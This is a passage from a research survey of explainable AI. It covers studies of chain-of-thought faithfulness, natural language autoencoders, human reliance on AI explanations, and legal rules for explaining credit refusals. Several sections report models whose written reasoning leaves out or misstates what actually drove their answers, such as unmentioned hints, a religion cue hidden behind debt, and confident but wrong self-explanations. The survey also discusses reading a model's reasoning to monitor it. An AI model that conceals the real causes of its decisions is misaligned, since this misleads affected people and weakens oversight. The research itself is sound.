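The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16–18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. Larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models also followed it more often than smaller ones. No model returned to the correct positions in more than 6% of cases, although the starting positions and the list of swaps were still in the prompt.

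To follow an alteration, a model also has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly, which small models often cannot do. Across all the models, following the altered step correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with getting the original steps right. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the alteration. Larger models still followed the alteration more often, and she concludes that size matters beyond ability. But a small model can get the early steps right and fail on the later ones, so this control does not fully separate reliance on the written steps from skill. A better control would give the model a correct partial solution and count how often it finishes without a mistake.

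The task also requires written steps. Without them, even the more capable models did no better than guessing when there were four or more swaps. A loan decision does not need a long chain of computation, so a model could make one without using the steps it writes.

### Predicting the model's next answer

If a bank's model explains that it refused an applicant because of her low balance, a reader should be able to guess what it would do if her balance were higher. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test. A predictor (a person or another language model) sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then tries again with the explanation added. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts instruct the predictor not to assume that the model will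 answer correctly, since the aim is to predict its mistakes as well.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. For the altered questions, they used real records that differed in one or two features. Five language models acted as predictors. The gain from explanations is the increase in the predictors' accuracy divided by their error rate without explanations, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

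This result shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that the information comes from the model's knowledge of itself. The team also gave the predictors explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In all five model families, the other model's explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the small remaining advantage, which they treat as evidence of self-knowledge. Any sensible argument for the answer could produce the rest of the gain, although the other model's explanation may also be true of the original model if both weigh the facts in similar ways.

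Karvonen and colleagues got a different result with open-ended requests from real conversations. They had Claude models look for unexpected behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 usually misdescribed the output of a piece of code, but almost never did after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Before training, the Qwen models' explanations of such behaviour did not help any of five predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

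Two differences between the studies could account for this. A patient record lists a few features, and an explanation that identifies the ones that matter will often help, whereas in a long prompt the cause could be almost any phrase. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that seemed surprising, so an ordinary argument for the answer was less likely to be the right explanation. People are most likely to want an explanation when behaviour is surprising.

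### When the designs disagree

These designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In the loan decisions described earlier, a sentence about religion changed the outcome, but the reasoning cited only debt. A cue test would count that reasoning as unfaithful. But editing the paragraph about debt might well change the decision, so the model would look faithful under the second design. Someone who read the reasoning might also correctly predict what happens when an applicant's debt changes, and be wrong only when the applicant's religion changes.

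The same conflict appears when researchers ask whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully.

| Study | Design | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Change the reasoning, ordinary tasks | Larger models often depend on it less |
| Xin | Change the reasoning, box task | Larger models depend on it more |
| Young | Add a cue | No clear relationship |
| Mayne and colleagues | Predict new answers | Rises among Qwen 3 models, no clear trend among proprietary ones |

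Some of the disagreement comes from differences in tasks and models, but measures also conflict when applied to the same models. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models whose expected ranking was known from what they put into words. All its measures distinguished the two, but one that tests whether the reasoning is necessary for the answer ranked them in the wrong order. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues trained models to do better on faithfulness measures and checked whether improvement on one measure carried over to another. They regard all existing measures as proxies and recommend using several.

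Testers should therefore choose a test design based on how the explanation will be used. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination needs the cue test. Someone who reads a model's reasoning to catch dangerous plans and stop the model needs to know that it cannot carry out such a plan without writing it down.

### Whether unfaithful accounts are still useful

Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can help people monitor it even if the reasoning does not mirror the underlying computation. The figures for the untrained Qwen3.5-397B support a limited version of this claim. When the model mentioned a hint, the hint had nearly always mattered, but the hint had also changed the answer about 39% of the time when the model did not mention it (62/159).

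This asymmetry depends on the hint. When the hint was a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, the same model never mentioned it, so its explanations gave no indication of whether the opinion had affected its answer.

The evidence that models' explanations mislead is strongest when they name a specific wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. In Mayne and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 let four men die in a traffic dilemma and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. It swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model,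 all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

A language model's explanation of its decision is useful for suggesting what to test. If a lending model's explanation mentions religion, the bank has good reason to change the religion given in the application and run the model again. But if a thousand explanations never mention religion, the bank still cannot conclude that religion had no effect.

The applicant is in a weaker position than the bank because she usually sees only the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But a final answer is much shorter than the reasoning and would leave out most of it anyway. A study could check whether models omit hints more often than other facts in their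 reasoning.

### Written descriptions of internal activity

A newer approach examines a model's internal activity instead of asking the model to explain itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words, and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check the descriptions directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes. The training therefore rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activity accurately.

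Accurate rebuilding does not show that a description is true or useful, because copying out the text that the model has just read would also help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore built tests with answers that can be marked right or wrong, using Qwen3-8B:

- **Influence of a hint.** The model answers a question wrongly after seeing a misleading mark. The researchers remove the mark and ask again to find out whether it caused the error. A judge then has to work this out from the description alone.
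- **Unstated knowledge.** The descriptions should reveal a fact about a text's author, such as their native language, that the model reports less accurately when asked.
- **Invented facts.** A tool fails, and the model makes up the missing value without saying so. The description should indicate that the value is invented.
- **Accuracy.** A judge checks each claim in the description against the text that the model had read.

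Scores on all the tests the team tracked rose early in training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a text was written, even though reconstruction of the activity kept improving. Scores on the hint test hardly rose after the early stage, whatever the team changed. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

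The hint test is the most relevant to explanation because it examines what caused an answer. The others mostly test whether a description identifies something present. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) bases its criticism on this distinction. For example, it accepts that experiments support descriptions of a model as being in a test, but argues that identifying such a state does not explain what the model does.

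Karvonen and colleagues found the same gap when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 these descriptions to help it predict the effects of editing a prompt, as it did no better than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Sparse autoencoders did not help either. All these tools could only read the model's activity, because a tool that could change the prompt would have let Claude run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

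## Experiments with people

Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a model's recommendation on each application and an explanation of that recommendation. To find out whether the explanation helps the officers, the bank has to run an experiment with people. Few XAI papers include such an experiment, and the existing experiments measure four different outcomes.

| Outcome | Usual measure | In the loan example |
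|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, trust or usefulness | Officers say the explanation is clear |
| Predicting the model | Guesses about the model's output on new cases | Officers can tell whom the model will refuse |
| Deciding better | Accuracy with and without the explanation | Officers approve more people who go on to repay |
| Relying on the model appropriately | Separate scores for cases where the model is right and wrong | Officers follow good recommendations and overrule bad ones |

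*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* groups the last two as "utility", which it separates from plausibility and faithfulness. The experiments support treating all four as separate, because an explanation can improve one outcome without changing the others.

### Early studies of saliency maps

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested whether people could predict the behaviour of a model that answered questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question, and guessed either whether the model would answer correctly or which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. The model's answers followed patterns that people could learn. For example, when asked about the colour of the grass, it often named a dominant colour in the picture, even if there was no grass.

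Some participants first practised on 50 examples and saw the model's response after each guess. This raised their accuracy on the next 50 examples from about 63% to 76% for predicting whether the model would answer correctly, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answer. Other participants got the same practice plus one of three explanations: a map of the model's attention, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over practice alone.

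Only 14 people took part in each version of each task, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The bar chart may also have contained little useful information, because a simple rule based on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted success only 60% of the time. But the researchers noticed while piloting the tasks that it was easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

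Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps slightly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's output. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, and half of them also saw saliency maps for the examples. The maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7% (p = .045).

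The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the classifier used, the share that a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, rose from 55% to 84%. Their confidence in their predictions did not change.

Even with the maps, participants scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes". The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants could not have known how often it did so, but they expected it to be right far more often than it was. They predicted its answer with 79% accuracy when it correctly found the animal, but with less than 50% accuracy when it made a mistake, which is what people most need to anticipate.

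### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines of text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

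| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence did not rise until they also saw the explanation. The explanation did not measurably improve accuracy, though with 27 people the experiment could have missed a small gain. The results do show that a rise in confidence is poor evidence of a rise in accuracy.

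Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, report a similar split in a task from surgery. Software aligns X-rays taken during an operation with an earlier 3D scan, and someone has to reject bad alignments before the surgeon drills. Weighted accuracy was 55% when participants worked alone, 71% when they saw an AI model's prediction, and 68% when they also saw a heatmap and a statement of whether the model was certain. The model alone reached 76%. Participants still gave higher ratings for trust and helpfulness when they had the explanations.

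The gap between 71% and 68% means very little. The study had five participants, all engineers, who each judged 12 cases per condition. The researchers used equal numbers of four kinds of case, then weighted the results by how common each kind is. The most common kind, bad alignments that the model correctly rejects, makes up 53% of real cases but would have had only 15 answers per condition, so changing one of them would move the total by 3.6 points. The study therefore provides no evidence that explanations improved accuracy, but it cannot show that they reduced it.

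*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies by Buçinca and colleagues. The first found that neither people's ratings nor their results on simplified tasks, such as guessing the AI's output, predicted how well they made decisions. The second tested designs that push people to think for themselves, for instance by making them decide before they see the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less, so a developer who chose by user ratings would have picked the less effective option.

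### Following good advice and catching bad advice

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how people use a model. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right. Agreement is how often people choose the model's answer when it is right, and recovery is how often they find the right answer when the model is wrong. Then:

accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery

Cohen and colleagues measured both rates in two further experiments, with 20 students in each condition. One used the visual puzzles and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

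| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer with AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: answer with expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

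On the puzzles, people who read a written explanation corrected 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option corrected 30. A test across all four kinds of AI support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The two conditions also used different AI models, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

Recovering from a wrong AI answer also depends on skill, because participants have to solve the puzzle as well as reject the answer. People without AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. The probabilities may have helped by showing participants a second candidate, which a written defence of the wrong answer would not do.

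The better kind of support depends on how often the model is right. If both rates in the table stayed the same, written explanations would give higher accuracy than probabilities once the model was right more than about 72% of the time. Above that point, people would gain more from following good advice than they lost by missing errors. A bank with an accurate model could therefore improve its overall results by adding explanations, even though its officers would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

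The LSAT experiment is the clearest case here of explanations helping people. Explanations written by ChatGPT-5 raised both agreement and recovery, and only the group that read them scored above 60%, which they would have scored by accepting every answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems because readers can compare them directly with the argument in the question. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, so one of them is probably a copying error.

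Even in this group, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation cannot help someone who ignores it. Spillner and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people.

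In one experiment, researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to pick the clearly wrong option. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

Carelessness alone does not explain this, since accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and people who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer. Participants spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their first choice as on one that didn't. Everyone who saw the hidden instruction had already given the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on. An officer who reads explanations this way would still miss cases where she and the model made the same wrong decision, or where the model made the right one for a discriminatory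 reason.

The rise in accuracy does not show that the explanations helped, because the figure includes participants who saw no explanations. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so participants could have done as well by accepting all its suggestions.

### Explanations that warn of bias

Some explanations are also meant to make decisions fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were right half the time, and the charts were randomly generated.

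Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The researchers measured bias as the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. Both gaps were smallest with the charts, and the researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that the number of decisions differed between conditions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, so the gaps in the first condition are based on only four decisions per group. Someone who is equally accurate for both groups can easily get three out of four right for one and two out of four for the other, a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

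| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are not evidence of bias in any condition. They shrink as the number of decisions grows, as we would expect of chance variation. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged this variation to be non-significant, but the calculation above suggests that it accounts for the whole pattern.

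They also report that the share of parole denials given to people who did reoffend rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is suspiciously low, because half the candidates reoffended, and people who are right 60% of the time on such a sample must be right in more than half of their denials overall. They may have counted participants who denied parole to nobody as 0%, and denying nobody would be more common with only eight decisions.

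The fall in usability is easier to accept. On a standard 100-point questionnaire, the system scored 76 without AI, 73 with recommendations and 65 with the charts.

### What the combined studies show

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The meta-analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and that explanations did not change this.

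Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback in any condition.

The table compares people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The differences are in Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

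| Condition | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. This suggests that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to trust. A loan officer, for example, might learn over time that the model's recommendations are poor when its explanation cites a short credit history.

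The evidence for this is still limited. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Feedback is also slow in many real jobs. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

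The −0.31 comes from comparing people who had explanations with the better of human and AI alone, not with people who had AI advice and no explanation. It therefore does not mean that explanations made people worse. If the AI is the stronger partner, a team can gain a lot from its advice and still have a negative score.

### How much an explanation could help

An experiment may find no benefit because the explanation contained nothing people didn't already know, because they failed to use it, or because the task offered little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the possible gain before measuring how much explanations help real people.

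They describe the task as a decision problem. A person chooses an action a, such as approving a loan, without knowing the state s, such as whether the applicant will repay. The payoff is u(a, s). An ideal decision-maker knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information v and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If V is the information available, its average payoff is:

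R(V) = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ]

Let R(∅) be the payoff with no information about the individual case, X the facts of the case, and H the decisions that people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three values:

- **Theoretic value:** R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from the facts of the case.
- **Human-complementary value:** R(X) − R(H), the part of this gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
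- **Behavioural value:** the average payoff of people who get the explanation minus that of people who do not.

Suppose a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 70% of loan applicants repay. Approving everybody gives R(∅) = 0.70. If an ideal reader of the files would score 0.85, the theoretic value is 0.15. If an ideal decision-maker who saw only the officers' decisions would score 0.82, that leaves 0.03 to gain beyond what the officers already know. Explanations that raised accuracy by one percentage point would achieve a third of that remaining gain, even though the experiment would look like a failure.

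The first two values do not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that it is worthless to the ideal decision-maker, who already has the facts of the case and the model's prediction, from which software computes the explanation. An explanation can help only people who fall short of this ideal, for instance by drawing their attention to facts they had overlooked. To compare explanations, the researchers calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who sees people's decisions would gain by also seeing the explanation.

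The method was applied to two earlier experiments that had opposite results. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | LIME heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
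| Fake reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive or negative | Four types, two sets of reviews | −2 to +1 | – |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, so explanations could add a lot. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and in the experiment on that task, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to the information in people's decisions. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor result, but they applied it after the result was known.

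The random heatmap's benefit is harder to explain in these terms. It carried no information about the review or the model, yet it helped almost as much as the real one. A possible reason is that highlighted words made people trust the model's predictions more, even when the highlighting was random, a finding from Lai and Tan's original study that Alqaraawi and colleagues note. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted meaningless features and still helped its users, is therefore plausible. Without the random heatmap as a placebo, the 10-point gain would have looked like a benefit of LIME's content.

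The method has practical limits. Researchers need to know the true state and agree on the payoffs, and agreement is difficult if a wrongful refusal and a bad loan harm different people. With text or images, almost every case is unique, so researchers have to group similar cases to estimate R(X), and the estimate depends on how they group them. The method also usually measures information about the world, such as whether an applicant will repay. An auditor who wants information about the model has to define the state differently, for example as whether the model uses postcodes.

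### Language models as stand-ins for people

Guo and colleagues include one such audit. The task was to judge from a model's most important SAE features whether it had learned from toxic comments. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, made the judgements instead of people. Seeing five features raised its accuracy by 4 points, but a human auditor might use the features differently.

Other researchers use language models to rate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on eight qualities such as clarity, usefulness for action and faithfulness. The model rated them in four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user. To check the ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. They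 report a strong correlation of .693 between the human and AI ratings.

That figure comes from 32 pairs of averages, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. Part of the agreement may come from differences between the qualities rather than between the explanations. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's average scores were 5.7 out of 7 for clarity and 2.9 for usefulness for action. If people also tend to score clarity high and usefulness for action low, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if GPT-5.4 cannot tell which of the four explanations is clearer.

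Correlating the ratings for one quality at a time avoids this problem but leaves only four data points per correlation. The results range from 1.0 for simplicity to −.89 for usefulness for action, where GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. Two unrelated rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so even the 1.0 is weak evidence. Fleischhauer and colleagues call these correlations exploratory. They also averaged GPT-5.4's ratings over the four roles before comparing them with people's, so the study does not test whether the model rates explanations the way real managers would.

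Even a much higher correlation would not show that the ratings measure faithfulness. GPT-5.4 saw a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and the explanation. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the human participants could run the model, so they could not check an explanation against what the model did. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −.13) to a removal-based metric, which has flaws but does test the model.

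The ratings did correlate with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input (.66 to .75). Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both measures. Since GPT-5.4 had information on which method produced each explanation, its ratings may also reflect the methods' reputations.

A language model's agreement with human ratings is equally weak evidence that explanations improve decisions. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, explanations raised people's confidence but left their accuracy unchanged. Anyone relying on a language model that reproduced those confidence ratings perfectly would have concluded that the explanations were worth adding. Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using a language model to screen many explanations and choose which ones to test with people, not to replace those tests. This is reasonable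 if the aim is to find explanations that people will like. But if a bank wants its officers to catch mistakes by the model being explained, the screening could discard the explanations that work best.

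## Legal duties and reporting standards for explanations in use

When a lender refuses an applicant, the law determines what the lender must tell her and how accurate the explanation must be, whereas in an experiment researchers choose what to compare an explanation with. US and EU law both require the explanation to match how the lender made the decision, but neither specifies a test for whether it does.

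### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, in a letter known as an adverse action notice. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. A refusal notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or minimum score is not enough.

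The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is more specific:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car.
- If the applicant passes a scoring system but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
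- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.

The first of these requires faithfulness, and part of that is easy to check. If a notice cites the age of the applicant's car and the model has no such input, the notice is false. It is harder to decide which of the model's inputs were the principal reasons.

The interpretation gives two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard awards points for each factor:

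| | Income | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 20 | 10 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 32 | 16 |
| Average for all applicants | 36 | 34 |

The rejected applicant scored 12 points lower on income and 6 points lower on credit history than people who narrowly passed, so by this comparison income is the main reason for her rejection. Compared with all applicants, she scored 16 points lower on income and 24 points lower on credit history, which makes credit history the main reason. The lender may use either method, or any other that gives "substantially similar" results to one of them. This is the closest the US rules come to a test, and they do not specify how similar the results must be.

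Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one first needs an attribution method to produce them. The rules give no guidance on which attribution method to choose.

Under the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the duty to give accurate reasons also covered decisions made with complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that this did not affect the regulation or its official interpretation. The CFPB then removed the "effects test", also known as disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of discriminatory results that the lender did not intend. Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions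 now that the test has been removed.

### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a way to generate these notices from a machine learning model, and the bank later applied for a patent. The patent application shows commercial interest but not that the bank uses the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as "credit history".
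2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the predicted log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)). Average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. This is a version of SHAP called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

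Shanklin and colleagues worked backwards from this procedure to find a faithfulness metric that would rank notices in the same order. For a notice N that names k factors, the metric is:

faithfulness = Corr( s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k )

Here s is the log-odds and D is a random group of factors that the tester changes to the reference's values. The second term is the share of the notice's factors that are in D. A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall further when D contains more of the notice's factors. Some groups are more likely than others. With four factors in total, for example, each group of one or three is twice as likely as each pair.

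The notice that the bank's procedure selects always gets the top score on this metric, because the metric is the procedure in another form. A high score is therefore no evidence that the procedure works. The exercise is useful because it exposes choices that need justification, and Shanklin and colleagues examine two of them.

The first is the reference profile. They argue that the legal setting supports a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than approved her, one of the two official methods uses people who narrowly passed as the reference, and the notice is meant to help her see where she fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. With that profile, the bank could cite a factor on which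 she does as well as many people it approves.

The second choice is how to divide an effect that two factors produce together, and the law gives no clear answer. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. When the factors are switched one at a time, whichever of credit history and utilisation switches second gets the whole 4, so each averages 2 over all possible orders.

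| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure in her credit file were wrong, correcting it would help her more than fixing either named factor, but the notice would not prompt her to check it.

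Ranking factors by the last column does not solve the problem. It would select credit history and utilisation, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, compared with 5.5 for the two factors that B-Shap identifies. The most useful pair to correct is late payments and either interacting factor, which lowers the log-odds by 7. Ranking by individual effects also fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the two missed payments in the earlier example, because correcting only one changes nothing.

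Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the B-Shap ranking has to explain why a factor's share of the total should decide whether the applicant hears about it. The regulation neither requires nor rules out that reading of "principal reasons".

### A right to an explanation in the European Union

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which the explanation appeared to be false. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. According to the judgment, the information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

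A court in Vienna had to decide what the agency still owed her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It appointed an expert, who said that she needed at least:

- the personal data used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

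The expert also proposed that, to allow this information to be checked, the agency hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the list included the data behind each score, she could apply the stated formula to that data and see whether it produced the same scores. This would test the explanation's faithfulness, but it would require other people's personal data.

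The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether an explanation must let the person check whether the decision was really based on it. It warned that companies could otherwise give incorrect information. In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the agency's actual result differed from the one it gave her, the agency also had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

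The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, but the ruling gives no method for checking it. The ruling discusses a separate right to verify accuracy, but only for the personal data used in the decision. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court had suggested that this body could also check whether the explanation was true. The CJEU told the authority or court to balance the competing rights and did not mention such a check.

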